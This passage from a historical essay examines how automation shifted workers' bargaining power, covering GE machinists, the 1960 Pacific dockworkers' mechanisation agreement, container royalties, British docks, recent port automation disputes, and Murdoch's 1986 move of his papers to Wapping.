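GE would have depended on different people under record-playback than under numerical control. Record-playback reduces the number of machinists an employer needs, but a machinist still has to make the first example of every new part. During a strike, an employer with a full library of tapes could try to keep making old parts by having strikebreakers run the machines, but new parts would have to wait. This limit also matters for AI systems trained on researchers' work.

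Workers who make the recordings may also be able to keep control of the process. A 1968 British survey by Erik Christenson, an adviser to the Trades Union Congress, found six record-playback boring machines in use. The machinists who ran them still earned their old pay rate and decided how the machines did the work. Six machines are too few to establish a general pattern, and Noble called it speculation that American unions could have won the same terms.

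With the skill relocated, the employer no longer needs a machinist to demonstrate each part, but it does need a programmer. MIT's engineers, few of whom had worked as machinists, soon found that programming was the main obstacle to making the machines profitable. The Air Force's standard programming language, APT, required large computers and programmers who knew advanced mathematics. At Lynn, GE started with programmers who knew little about machining, then had to promote machinists into the job. These programmers were hard to replace, and a shop that kept changing its products could not go long without them.

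The programmers also had leverage, but managers could hope that office staff would be less willing to strike than machinists. The 1946 Schenectady strike offered mixed evidence for this. GE settled separately with the draftsmen, and its engineers tried to get past the pickets, but the office workers joined the walkout.

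## Container ports and the dockworkers' unions, 1956-2026

Dockworkers on the US Pacific coast negotiated over machines in 1960, when most cargo was still handled piece by piece, whereas General Electric's machinists fought over machines that the company had already installed. The dockworkers agreed to let employers use machines and smaller crews in return for bonuses, pensions and a guaranteed income. By 1977 the coast's ports were handling almost three times as much cargo with half the labour. The dockworkers who remained could still stop a port, and many now earn more than $100,000 a year.

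### Loading by hand

Before containers, a cargo ship carried thousands of separate barrels, bales, sacks and crates. Dockworkers, whom Americans call longshoremen, piled these on a board on the dock. A winch driver lifted the board over the ship and lowered it through a hatch, and the men in the hold stowed each piece by hand. A tight stow used every corner of the hold and kept the cargo from shifting at sea. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* calls a tight stow the pride of the skilled longshoreman.

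Longshoremen learned their work on the job, without a formal apprenticeship. Their leverage came less from scarce skill than from controlling who could work and from the cost of delay. A ship earns nothing while it waits in port. Until 1934, bosses on the Pacific coast picked the men they wanted each morning. After a long and bloody strike that year, a federal board recognised the union and set up union-controlled hiring halls, which shared work among registered men. In 1937 these longshoremen formed their own union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges.

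The men then stopped work repeatedly to win rules about how they did their jobs. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, cites a count of more than 20 major port strikes and about 1,300 local stoppages between 1934 and 1948. One rule limited a sling load to 2,100 pounds, which stopped bosses from speeding up the men in the hold. Another required eight men in each hold. Carlsson writes in *Mechanization on the Waterfront* that most jobs needed only two or four men at a time, so they worked "four-on, four-off", with half playing cards while the other half worked.

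### What the container changed

In April 1956 the trucking magnate Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. Workers at a factory or depot pack a container, a truck or train brings it to the port, and a crane lifts it onto the ship. Longshoremen still operate the cranes and lash the containers down, but they no longer handle the goods inside.

Containers cut the longshore work on a ship from 11,088 man-hours to about 850, according to Waterfront Action. Some cargoes had already gone through a similar change. Unloading a ship full of sugar in sacks took five gangs seven ten-hour shifts, or 6,650 man-hours. When Hawaii's growers began shipping loose sugar in 1942, the same job took 1,000 man-hours.

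Productivity across the Pacific coast rose more slowly, because ports converted one at a time and much cargo still travelled loose. Keesling's figures, which count a ton of dry bulk cargo as a fifth of a ton, show how productivity rose over time.

| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Longshore hours (million) | Tons per hour | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
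| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

Growing trade hid the effect at first, and longshoremen worked more hours in 1966 than in 1960. Over the next eleven years, their hours fell by more than half. The employers paid almost four times as much for an hour of labour in 1977 as in 1960, but a third less for the labour to move each ton, even before adjusting for inflation.

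### Why shipping companies wanted containers

McLean was looking for cheaper transport. He had first thought of carrying truck trailers by sea to avoid crowded coastal roads. Marc Levinson's history of the container, *The Box*, puts the cost of loading loose cargo in 1956 at $5.83 a ton, and the cost on McLean's first voyage at less than 16 cents. A saving that large would have attracted shipowners even if their dockworkers had never joined a union.

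On the Pacific coast, the union's rules gave employers another reason to mechanise. *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves*, a history published by IBEW 1245, a Californian electricians' union, says the growing number of rules irritated employers so much that they came to see mechanisation as the solution. But the rules also raised labour costs and kept ships in port longer, so employers who wanted to escape them may simply have wanted to save money.

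The container was therefore a very different case from McCormick's moulding machines. Shipping companies adopted it mainly to save money and time, and it would have spread even if there had been no quarrel with the unions. The employers' desire for control is clearer from what they paid for in 1960.

### The agreement of 18 October 1960

The ILWU negotiated with the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which represented shipping lines and the firms that loaded their ships. Their *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change working methods, use labour-saving devices and avoid hiring unnecessary men. It then went through the old rules one by one.

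| Subject | Old rule or practice | From 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Sling loads | No more than 2,100 pounds | The limit applied only where the work had not changed since the 1930s; elsewhere the employer chose a safe load |
| Cargo on pallets | Longshoremen set it on the dock, unpacked it and often repacked it | It could go straight to or from the ship |
| Men in the hold | Eight | Four, plus two to unload or four to load by hand |
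| Breaks | Four-on, four-off | Banned |
| New methods | The men could stop work until they agreed on the crew | The employer could set the crew while the dispute went through the grievance procedure |

The union kept a ban on "speed up", which the memorandum defined as an onerous workload for an individual. Higher output from machines or smaller crews did not count as speed up. The union also kept its jurisdiction over the dock. If an employer wanted cargo sorted or put on pallets there, longshoremen had to do it, but cargo that arrived packed needed no further handling. The memorandum never mentions containers, but this clause suited them well because other workers could pack them miles away.

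Longshoremen also gave up most of their freedom to stop work. They had to carry on as ordered during a dispute unless there was a real danger to health or safety, an exception the union promised would not "be used as a gimmick". If any port stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day. An unofficial stoppage in Seattle could therefore cost longshoremen in San Diego money.

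In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside. About $3 million of each year's money went to early retirement, lump sums and death benefits, and $2 million to guaranteeing the men's income. A longshoreman who retired early received $7,920. The guarantee covered 35 hours' pay a week, but only if machines or the new rules had reduced the work, not if trade fell in a recession. If the fund ran short, the benefits would be reduced to what it could cover.

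The guarantee never paid out, because average hours stayed above 35 a week until the agreement ended in 1966. The union distributed the $13 million surplus as bonuses of about $1,200 a man.

### Why Bridges sold the rules

At a union meeting in 1957, Bridges asked delegates whether they wanted to continue their "policy of guerrilla resistance" or adopt a more flexible policy and "buy specific benefits in return". He thought it absurd to expect employers to keep paying for human muscle when machines were so much stronger. He wanted longshoremen to get what they called a "share of the machine".

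The union's position was also weaker than it looked. High handling costs were driving coastal cargo onto trucks and trains, and Keesling writes that the leaders feared the government would impose worse terms if they refused to change. The ILWU had few allies, because the main federation of industrial unions had expelled it in 1950 during an anti-communist campaign, and the government had spent years trying to deport Bridges. In 1959 Bridges tried to arrange joint bargaining with the Atlantic dockworkers' union, whose president later said he had meant to make it "crystal clear" that he wanted nothing to do with Bridges.

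Under Bridges, the union gave up its work rules in return for payment while employers still needed its consent to change them. By the time New York's printers made a similar bargain in 1974, one of their publishers could already print without them.

He may still have sold too cheaply. The employers paid about $29 million in all. Keesling cites an estimate that their net gain by 1966 was $120 million, and Carlsson puts their savings at $200 million. Most of this came from dropping the rules rather than from containers, which were still uncommon on the coast. The economist Paul Hartman, whom Keesling also cites, estimated that productivity had risen by about 32 per cent by 1964 and named the end of restrictive practices as the most important cause.

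### Who objected and who was left out

More than a third of the members who voted in 1960 opposed the agreement. The writer Eric Hoffer, who worked as a longshoreman in San Francisco, said his generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited from earlier men. Others complained about the work itself. Sling loads grew so much that men called them "Bridges loads" in graffiti on the piers.

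The guarantee and the bonuses went only to men who were fully registered in 1960. These "A men" ranked above the partly registered "B men", who got what work the A men left, and casual workers, who had no registration. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, a hostile account from the period, says that the B men and casuals did most of the work in the hold, where the speed-up was worst. The older A men mostly worked on deck or on the dock.

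Lim, a historian of the San Francisco waterfront, notes that employers and the union increased the number of B men in these years, and that many were young and black. In 1963, 82 of them lost their jobs, without just cause in Lim's view, and they fought the union and the employers in court for 17 years. The agreement had divided a workforce that used to share an interest in resisting machines, because an A man close to retirement could now gain from a change that left a B man without a career.

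The second agreement, in 1966, widened the gap. It raised the bonus for a man who retired with 25 years' service to $13,000, and deducted $83.33 for every month he stayed after qualifying, up to a total of $3,000. It also dropped the income guarantee. This time 42 per cent of the members voted against the agreement.

### The strike of 1971-72

On 1 July 1971, when the second agreement ran out, the ILWU closed every port on the US Pacific coast outside Alaska. The union and employers both accepted a wage of $5 an hour for the first year and were ten cents apart for the second. They disagreed more seriously about who would pack containers, how much income employers would guarantee, and who would drive the cranes.

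The union's hiring hall had always sent men to different employers from one job to the next. The employers now wanted "steady men", skilled operators who would work for one company all the time. They had spent heavily on container cranes and wanted drivers who knew the equipment and would turn up every day. The union feared that these men would become tied to the company instead of the hall, and employers had good reason to want this, because a few crane drivers could hold up a whole terminal.

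President Nixon obtained an injunction under the Taft-Hartley Act, which sent the men back to work in October, after 100 days on strike. They walked out again in January for another 34 days, even though the employers had by then offered most of the money the union wanted for its guarantee. The settlement raised wages and benefits by 34.3 per cent over 17 months, although a federal pay board then cut the first year's increase. It also guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week, put a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port, and left the steady men in place.

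In an article on the strike, Johnston calls it a painful blow to a union already weakened by its earlier contracts. That is too gloomy about the money, which was good by any standard. But he is right about control. Longshoremen shut the whole coast for more than four months and regained little of the control over machines that they had sold in 1960.

### The Atlantic coast

Dockworkers from Maine to Texas belonged to the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which resisted containers for longer than the Pacific dockworkers did. Its first large gain came in November 1960, a month after the Pacific agreement, when an arbitration board in New York ordered shipping companies to pay for every ton in containers that workers outside the union had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The rate was 35 cents a ton on an ordinary ship and $1 on a ship built or largely converted for containers.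 The *Master Contract*, the ILA's current agreement with the employers' group USMX, still reprints the ruling.

From the mid-1960s, New York's employers also guaranteed registered men a yearly income in exchange for smaller work gangs. Men who had lost their work to containers drew this pay for decades. *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (Levinson, 2012) reports that a tax on containers was still funding it in 2005.

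Bridges had accepted a fixed sum for the Pacific fund, so employers kept nearly all the gains when productivity rose faster than anyone had expected. The Atlantic tax, called the container royalty, was better for the ILA in this respect because it brought in more money with every extra ton. By the 2010s employers were paying several such charges, which totaled $5.10 a ton.

The union could not raise these charges indefinitely, because cargo could go elsewhere. In 2015 it agreed to cut the total to 55 cents on Caribbean trade through its southern ports, after both sides accepted that the full amount made it hard for companies using ILA labour to compete.

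### Britain

Under Britain's National Dock Labour Scheme of 1947, boards run jointly by employers and unions kept a register of dockers in most large ports, and by law only registered dockers could do dock work there. The scheme covered nearly 80,000 men in its early years. It left out some small ports, including Felixstowe, which later grew into the country's largest container port.

The scheme did not cover inland depots either. By 1972 companies were packing containers at depots in and around London, using workers who earned less than dockers. Dockers picketed the depots and the trucks that served them. A new industrial court ordered the dockers to stop, and in July it jailed five shop stewards who refused. Dockers, newspaper printers and others walked out in protest, the Trades Union Congress called a one-day general strike, and the court released the men within a week.

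A national dock strike followed almost at once and lasted about three weeks. It won higher severance pay and a promise that registered dockers would not be laid off against their will, so if an employer closed, others had to take on its men. But most of the depot work stayed outside the scheme. Like the American unions, British dockers had found it easier to win security for themselves than to keep the cargo handling that moved inland.

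In April 1989 Margaret Thatcher's government announced that it would abolish the scheme. Only about 9,400 registered dockers were left. Employers went to court and delayed a strike until July, by which time Parliament had passed the law abolishing the scheme. The dockers then stopped work in many of the scheme's ports, but Felixstowe and other ports outside it kept running, and the union called off the strike after three weeks. Dismissed dockers could claim up to £35,000, and most had left the industry within a few years.

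Over the twenty years before 1989, containers reduced the number of British dockers and moved trade to ports outside the National Dock Labour Scheme. In 1989, a change in the law was enough to defeat the dockers, and no new machine was needed. Their guarantee was in legislation rather than a contract, so Parliament could end it whenever it had the votes, without waiting for it to expire.

### Work that moved inland

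When the union and employers signed the Pacific agreement, they did not foresee how much dock work would move away from the docks. Longshoremen once tracked cargo, repaired equipment, moved goods to nearby warehouses and planned how to load each ship so that it stayed stable. Levinson describes how warehouses and repair shops moved miles inland, while office workers with computers took over planning the loading and checking the cargo. The union has spent decades trying to keep or regain jurisdiction over this work.

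Sometimes most of a port's shipping moved elsewhere. San Francisco's piers had little room for stacks of containers, while Oakland, across the bay, had plenty of land, direct railway lines and new cranes. By the mid-1970s San Francisco had lost most of its shipping. Carlsson says the 1960 agreement killed the port, but the lack of space would have been a problem whatever the union had signed. Levinson credits the same agreement with making Los Angeles and Long Beach the country's largest container ports.

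The ILA has tried to write its claims to work into other companies' contracts. Under the current agreement, a shipping line that sells its chassis, the wheeled frames on which trucks pull containers, must make the buyer promise to keep using ILA mechanics until September 2030. Timekeeping done by computer also belongs to the union. Employers may not truck containers in batches to a storage yard to avoid ILA labour.

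### Small groups that can stop a port

Because containers concentrate so much trade in a few terminals, a small group of workers can now stop a great deal of it. In 2012 a few hundred office clerks struck at Los Angeles and Long Beach over work they feared losing. Thousands of longshoremen refused to cross their picket lines, and the dispute affected about $1 billion of trade a day.

Watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach were in the same position in November 2026. About 250 of them check identification and patrol at six terminals. *Strike Threat Looms at Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach* (Schuler, 2026) reports that they are only 2 per cent of the ILWU's workforce there, but that the terminals handle about 85 per cent of Long Beach's cargo and a third of Los Angeles's. The employers' last published offer would have raised a full-time watchman's average earnings from more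 than $170,000 a year to $198,000. The two sides reached a deal on 21 November, hours after a strike could have begun. It still needed the members' approval, according to gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026).

The reported dispute was about pay, not automation, but it shows that workers can have the power to stop a port without having skills that are hard to replace. Employers could train new guards fairly quickly, but they could not easily replace the thousands of longshoremen, clerks and foremen who were expected to respect the guards' picket line. If those workers had crossed it, the guards would have had little leverage.

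### Automation since 2024

The ILA struck from Maine to Texas on 1 October 2024, its first strike along the whole coast since 1977. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* estimates that 20,000 workers took part, while Fortune (2025) estimates 45,000. President Biden declined to seek an injunction. After three days the employers offered to raise pay by 62 per cent over six years, taking the top rate from $39 to $63 an hour, and the strikers returned to work while talks continued on automation.

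Those talks broke down in November over semi-automated yard cranes, which stack containers partly without human input. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, workers guide the final lift by video, so one person can look after several cranes. A terminal operator told the shipping news site gCaptain that the union's president, Harold Daggett, had demanded an end to crane operations that ran without people. President-elect Trump then backed the union, and the two sides settled in January 2025. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced that nearly 99 per cent of its voting members had approved the contract, which it said gave them "full protections against automation".

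The contract is less absolute than that:

- Employers may not build fully automated terminals or use equipment "devoid of human interaction" before October 2030. They also may not use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships.
- They may introduce other technology after negotiating the crew with the local union. If the two sides cannot agree, the question goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final.
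- Existing semi-automated yard cranes can keep their present crews. New ones need an operator who controls the movement of the load, with at least one operator for each crane when the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.
- An employer that breaks these rules can owe $10,000 a day. If it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labour.

The ILA can therefore veto full automation, but an arbitrator can approve a partly automated system over its objections. The contract also requires employers to finish this procedure before they buy the equipment. This makes it hard for employers to keep a machine in reserve as a threat, and it protects them from spending millions on cranes before they know how many people they must hire to run them.

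Labor Notes, which supports the unions, argues that employers want automation partly to weaken strikes and slowdowns. Employers have an obvious interest in doing that, but automated cranes also let them fit more containers into the same space and pay fewer operators. To keep working through any strike, a terminal would have to run without its clerks, mechanics and guards as well as its crane drivers.

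On the Pacific coast, employers already have the rights they bought in 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) quotes a clause in the current contract that forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices, in almost the same words as the 1960 memorandum. Today's dockworkers still work under those terms, though the men who received the bonuses retired long ago. One terminal at Long Beach uses driverless trucks and cranes. The labour historian Salem Elzway told Fortune (2024) that disputes over automation are really about who controls production, and that the Pacific dockworkers gave up some of that control in 1960.

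Australian dockworkers are fighting port operator DP World's plan to use automated trucks at its four container terminals. Their union says the plan could threaten up to 1,000 jobs, about 60 per cent of the workforce (The Maritime Executive, *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*, July 2026). The union wants a 28-hour week with no loss of pay for members whose jobs are at risk. It cannot lawfully strike until its contract expires in 2028, so it is advertising to the public and asking the government to change the law.

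## The Wapping dispute, 1986-87

New York's newspaper printers gave up control over typesetting in 1974 in exchange for guaranteed jobs. London's printers still controlled typesetting in January 1986, when they struck against News International, Rupert Murdoch's company, which published the *Sun*, the *News of the World*, the *Times* and the *Sunday Times*. The company dismissed about 5,500 people and moved all four papers to a plant it had secretly equipped and staffed at Wapping, in London's old docks. The strikers picketed for a year and never got their jobs back. Computer typesetting at Wapping made compositors unnecessary, but most of the people dismissed were not compositors.

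### What the London print unions controlled

The National Graphical Association (NGA), a craft union, represented the compositors and some other skilled printers in the national press, known as Fleet Street after the London street where it grew up. The much larger Society of Graphical and Allied Trades (SOGAT) represented most of the other production workers, along with clerks, librarians and cleaners.

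Blissett's *Fatally Divided* describes the print unions' control over production work, based on interviews with 85 union officers and members and four newspaper managers. A newspaper could fill a production job only with the person the union chose from its unemployed members. The unions also decided how many people worked each shift and who did which task. Murdoch claimed that every national newspaper had between 50 and 300 per cent more production staff than it needed. The unions' workplace branches, called chapels, did much of their own bargaining and often stopped work without asking their national leaders.

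In the mid-1970s publishers and national union leaders drew up a plan called Programme for Action. Papers would bring in computers, and printers would get voluntary retirement, severance pay, better pensions and retraining. Union members voted the plan down, according to *Why Wapping*, a London Review of Books article by someone who had spent two years planning a computer system for one of the papers. The more serious newspapers had also discussed a private fallback, a shared plant on a new site that would print without union agreement, but they could not cooperate well enough to build it.

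Brenda Dean, SOGAT's general secretary from 1985, later put much of the blame on chapel leaders. At a seminar summarised in History & Policy's *Going to the Press* (2011), she said they saw the plan as a threat to their local power and believed they could carry on as before because a publisher could not afford to miss a day's paper.

### The *Times* shutdown and Warrington

The Thomson company, which then owned the *Times* and the *Sunday Times*, tried to force the change in 1978. It wanted to cut staff and let journalists type their own copy into the typesetting system, a practice called direct entry. When the unions refused, it closed both papers for almost a year. Blissett calls this a strike, but the union-side timeline in the Morning Star's *News International dispute* calls it a lockout. "Lockout" is more accurate because the company suspended publication to get its terms accepted.

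Thomson's only fallback was to stop publishing. When it tried to print in Frankfurt, the unions stopped that too. The papers returned in November 1979 with compositors still doing the typing. Blissett says Thomson settled so that it could sell the titles. Murdoch bought them in 1981. National union leaders had urged the chapels to compromise, so winning made the chapels more confident in their own judgement.

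A much smaller publisher, Selim "Eddie" Shah, did better in 1983. He owned a group of weekly papers in north-west England and hired non-union staff for a new typesetting and printing works. NGA members at his other sites struck, and the union sent large numbers of pickets to his plant at Warrington. It also told members at other companies not to handle his papers. This was secondary action, meaning action against an employer other than the strikers' own. The Employment Acts of 1980 and 1982 had made most secondary action unlawful and allowed employers to sue the union itself. The High Court fined the NGA heavily and then seized its assets.

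The Warrington pickets had delayed Shah's lorries several times, but a weekly paper can arrive a few hours late without losing many readers. The print unions reasoned that the same delays would badly hurt a daily. Dean said Murdoch had personally advised Shah, and called the Warrington dispute a dry run for Wapping. Whether or not Murdoch was already planning a similar fight, he could see from Warrington that a publisher might beat the NGA in court while still publishing its papers.

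### Preparing the plant in secret

Murdoch bought the Wapping site in 1978, well before he planned to print there without the unions. Lang, a *Times* librarian and union representative whom the company later dismissed, gives a practical reason for the purchase in *How the strike was provoked*: the *Sun* was earning about £26 million a year on worn-out presses near Fleet Street, and breakdowns threatened that income more than disputes did.

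The company began negotiating with the chapels in 1983 over who would work at the new plant. In January 1985 the *News of the World* press crews accepted its terms, but within weeks the company broke off the talks. In March it announced that Wapping would print a new paper, the *London Post*. The *Post* never appeared. Announcing it gave the company an innocent explanation for the activity at the plant while it prepared to move its existing papers there.

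To replace the compositors, the company bought a computer system from Atex, a subsidiary of Kodak. According to ColdType, an online magazine, Atex already had about 500 newspaper customers, so Murdoch was buying a tried system. The Morning Star timeline says he ordered equipment worth £10 million in February 1985 and had it tested from March at a separate site in Woolwich. The Independent reports that the company brought specialists from the United States to install it.

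The company also found many of the people it needed to run the presses through the electricians' union, the EETPU. The union's London press branch had earlier lost a large group of members to a print union. Murdoch asked the EETPU's leader, Eric Hammond, whether electricians could set up the machinery. Hammond recalled answering, "Not only that, they could operate it as well" (quoted by Lang). Recruitment through the union began in July in Southampton and Glasgow, far from the London chapels. The EETPU hoped to become the only recognised union at the plant, but Murdoch never signed an agreement with it.

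Fleet Street's papers normally left London by train, and the rail unions could have refused to carry them. In June News International therefore signed an indemnity that let TNT, a road haulage company, buy £7 million worth of vehicles and hire staff. British Rail later sued the publisher for breaking its contract.

Under the 1980 Act, a union in dispute with one employer could extend its action only to that employer's immediate customers and suppliers. As a last, legal preparation, Murdoch set up about half a dozen separate companies between his newspapers, the printing plant and the wholesalers. Ron Leighton, a Labour MP and former *Sun* printer, explained in the Commons that a *Times* printer who picketed Wapping would now be picketing a different employer, and that a wholesaler that used to be the newspapers' immediate customer was now one company further away (Hansard, 1986).

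### Why the company hid it

Unlike the owner in the bargaining example, who gains by letting the workers know about the machine, Murdoch had to hide his until it worked. The London papers were his business's main source of profit, and he was borrowing heavily to buy six American television stations for $1.55 billion. If the unions had struck before Wapping was ready, he would have lost the income his lenders were counting on.

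Other publishers had done the same. In 1814 John Walter II, owner of the *Times*, feared that his printers would smash a new steam press, so he installed it in another building. The new press made over 1,000 impressions an hour, compared with 250 on the old one. Walter told his men about it only after it had printed the paper. In the early 1970s a newspaper in Virginia put photocomposing equipment in a neighbouring building and trained managers and other non-union staff to use it. When its printers struck, the newspaper sold their old machines for scrap. The *Washington Post* also trained managers before the pressmen's strike of 1975.

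Murdoch's secret partly leaked. By the summer of 1985, maintenance workers were warning that the plant would print all four papers with a different workforce. The company denied it, and the EETPU said its members were only installing and testing equipment. In early September, someone smuggled out a dummy copy of the *Sun* printed at the plant.

Blissett thinks this was the unions' best chance. A union interviewee said that Murdoch was not yet ready to produce his papers without the printers. News International managers told Blissett that a strike then would have won concessions, including recognition of the unions at Wapping. He interviewed only two of them, years afterwards, but Murdoch's debts make their account believable. But members of one of the main SOGAT branches voted by 520 to 306 against a 24-hour strike. Some did not believe the warnings. Others feared that the company would lock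 them out, now that it could do some printing without them, and did not know whether their national leaders would support them.

Blissett attributes much of this confusion to a long personal feud between Dean and the London chapel leaders. The law made the confusion worse. A union that approved a strike without a ballot risked heavy damages, so Dean could not openly tell the chapels to walk out, and neither side trusted the other enough to discuss a strike privately.

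### The strike and the dismissals

In the autumn the company presented its terms for the *London Post*. It wanted a legally binding ban on strikes, no closed shop, no bargaining with chapels, and complete freedom to set staffing and bring in technology. Union members called this the "serfs' charter". In January 1986 the company gave notice that it would end its agreements at the other four papers in six months, and printed a section of the *Sunday Times* at Wapping. SOGAT members voted to strike by 3,534 to 752, and NGA members by 843 to 117.

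The last meeting before the strike was on 23 January. By then the unions had offered direct entry, binding arbitration and a ballot before any strike. Murdoch refused to recognise them at Wapping and said he would cut the workforce from 5,500 to 1,500. The unions called the strike for the following evening. The NGA's general secretary, Tony Dubbins, said that "a management that wants a strike can usually get one" (quoted in the London Review of Books).

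The company had good reason to want a strike. In December its solicitors had told it that the cheapest way to get rid of its workforce was to dismiss people while they were on strike. "The idea is to catch as many employees in the net as possible," they wrote, in a passage that Leighton read to the Commons. They also suggested keeping piles of dismissal letters at the exits. An employer could defeat claims for unfair dismissal if it dismissed everyone taking part in a strike and did not rehire only some of them. The strikers also lost their redundancy pay, the compensation owed to workers whose jobs disappear. Blissett traces the advice to the Employment Act of 1982, but the basic rule was already in an Act of 1978, passed under a Labour government.

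Some staff received the letters as they left work on the Friday evening, and others when they arrived on the Monday. The company also posted letters to people on holiday or sick leave whom it expected to join the strike, according to the Marx Memorial Library's *Wapping Dispute*.

The company told its journalists, about 700 people who had until then been on neither side, to move to Wapping or lose their jobs. It offered £2,000 and private health insurance to those who went. Their union, the National Union of Journalists, instructed them not to go. The *Sun*'s journalists voted 100 to 8 to go. Only about fourteen of the 700 refused at first, though others left later.

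Greg Neale, one of the journalists who refused, told the History & Policy seminar that the money was a strong inducement but that colleagues also resented the print unions. The chapels had shut journalists out of the talks on new technology. When the *Sun*'s journalists had gone on strike about a year earlier, the printers had kept producing the paper. Like the pressmen at the *Washington Post*, the London printers had little support in the newsroom.

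The move disrupted production at first. The *Times* and the *Sun* missed a day, although trucks left Wapping with the first Sunday papers, according to a report from that weekend in Papers Past. *Sympathy strike cuts Murdoch print run*, also in Papers Past, reported that a strike by about 2,000 printers and other production workers in northern England left the *News of the World* a million copies short. Within weeks, output was close to normal.

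### Pickets, wholesalers and the courts

The strikers could not stop the presses, so they tried to keep the papers from reaching the shops. They picketed Wapping day and night to hold up the lorries, and SOGAT told its members at the wholesalers to refuse News International's papers.

Both tactics worked at first. Late lorries missed the wholesalers' delivery rounds, and Murdoch was worried enough to speak to the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and the home secretary. They assured him the police would do everything they could to get the papers out on time. The police closed roads, stopped residents from reaching their homes and, from mid-February, used horses and riot equipment against the crowds. Even so, a demonstration of 7,000 people in March delayed the papers by five hours.

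The wholesalers' boycott held in London, Glasgow and Liverpool but was patchy elsewhere. SOGAT was weakly organised in many depots, and its members there risked breaking the law to help London printers who earned much more than they did. Blissett adds that many provincial officials disliked the London chapel leaders and made little effort.

News International obtained injunctions against the boycott within days. The unions had not balloted the wholesale workers, as an Act of 1984 required, so the judges could rule against them without relying on Murdoch's new companies. SOGAT ignored the order. On 10 February the High Court fined it £25,000 and seized its assets, worth about £17 million. The NGA, which had already lost its assets once over Warrington, withdrew its instruction to boycott and was only fined.

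SOGAT held out for three months. With its accounts frozen and its officials' cars impounded, it could barely represent its other members. In May its executive voted by 22 to 11 to end the boycott and recover the money. The London branches called the vote a betrayal.

Managers told Blissett that a complete national boycott would have forced them to negotiate before the courts could stop it. The dates partly support this. The company got its injunctions almost at once, but the court did not seize SOGAT's money until seventeen days after the strike began. The company could not have gone that long without selling papers. The law was more effective against a partial boycott, because the company could keep selling most of its papers while the courts penalised SOGAT.

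### The end of the strike

Murdoch offered compensation several times. In May he also offered the unions the old *Sunday Times* building and its presses so they could start their own paper. SOGAT members rejected this by 2,081 to 1,415, and voted down an improved offer in the autumn by a wider margin. Neither offer included guaranteed jobs or union recognition.

In July a judge limited the pickets to six at each site but allowed demonstrations nearby. By then the unions were running short of money. SOGAT had spent more than £3 million nationally, and in late 1986 its members across the country voted 51,187 to 44,265 against paying an extra 58 pence a week to support the strikers.

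On 24 January 1987 a march to mark the strike's anniversary ended in hours of fighting with the police, who estimated the crowd at 12,500, according to the home secretary's statement in Hansard (1987). The company then threatened to take SOGAT back to court for breaching the July order. On 5 February the union's executive voted by 23 to 9 to end the strike without asking the strikers. The NGA, which had far fewer members in the dispute, gave up the next day. Its leaders advised against continuing alone.

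Sources disagree about the number of arrests and injuries. The TUC's *The Wapping Dispute* and Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)* both give 1,262 arrests, while Haire (2018), in *The Wapping Dispute*, gives 1,500. The museum says 410 police officers were injured over the whole dispute, but a written answer in Hansard (1987) shows that the count had reached 410 by 9 January, before the anniversary march. Haire gives 547, and Lord Harris of Greenwich told the House of Lords two days after the march that more than 600 officers had been injured (Hansard). Many demonstrators were also hurt. Blissett counts more than 250 injuries on a single night in May 1986, and the Morning Star counts 100.

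### What the machinery did

The computers let the company do without compositors but did much less to replace anyone else. Leighton told the Commons that Wapping's presses were second-hand, sixteen years old and of the same kind the strikers had been running. Only about 1,000 of the strikers belonged to the NGA, and some of those were not compositors. Most of the other 4,500 lost their jobs because the company gave their work to new workers or another firm, or chose to run the same kind of machine with fewer people.

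The best-known staffing figures are misleading. The TUC and Haire both say that 670 new printers at Wapping did the work of 6,800 people on Fleet Street. But the 6,800 is larger than the number the company dismissed, and those dismissed included clerks, librarians and telephonists as well as printers. The 670 also excludes TNT's drivers, who took over much of the distribution. Murdoch himself planned to cut jobs from 5,500 to 1,500, a reduction of 73 per cent, compared with the 90 per cent implied by the TUC's figures. Much of that planned cut came from ending the unions' staffing rules, which suggests that he was right about overstaffing, though not necessarily about its extent.

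The printers have always denied that they were fighting new technology. Leighton pointed out that the *Daily Mirror* and the *Mail on Sunday* already used computer typesetting with the unions' agreement. A former member of the strike committee told the History & Policy seminar that his chapel had wanted to move to Wapping because the old buildings were unsafe. In 2026, Dubbins still argued in the *Morning Star* that technology was not the issue.

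This is a fair account of the talks in 1985-86. The *News of the World* press crews had accepted the company's terms a year before the strike, and Murdoch turned down an offer that included direct entry. The account is less accurate for the previous decade, when the chapels defeated Programme for Action and kept direct entry out of the *Times*. In January 1986 the unions also wanted guaranteed jobs for life, so agreement on the computers would not have settled how many people the company employed. New York's publishers had given such a guarantee in 1974 because they still wanted their printers' consent, but Murdoch no longer needed his own printers' consent.

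Murdoch could have introduced the same technology while still recognising a union, as his Australian company did. It negotiated the changes and paid generous severance to those who left. The technology therefore explains why the compositors' skill lost its value, but not why News International stopped dealing with the print unions.

### Labour, law and police

The substitute workforce mattered most in the first few days. Without the workers the electricians' union recruited, Murdoch would have had computers but no one to run the presses, much like Thomson in 1978. He had spent months training press crews, but he could not have replaced 700 reporters and editors over a weekend. If most of the journalists had stayed out, he could probably have filled thin papers with news agency reports for a while, but he would have lost readers to his rivals.

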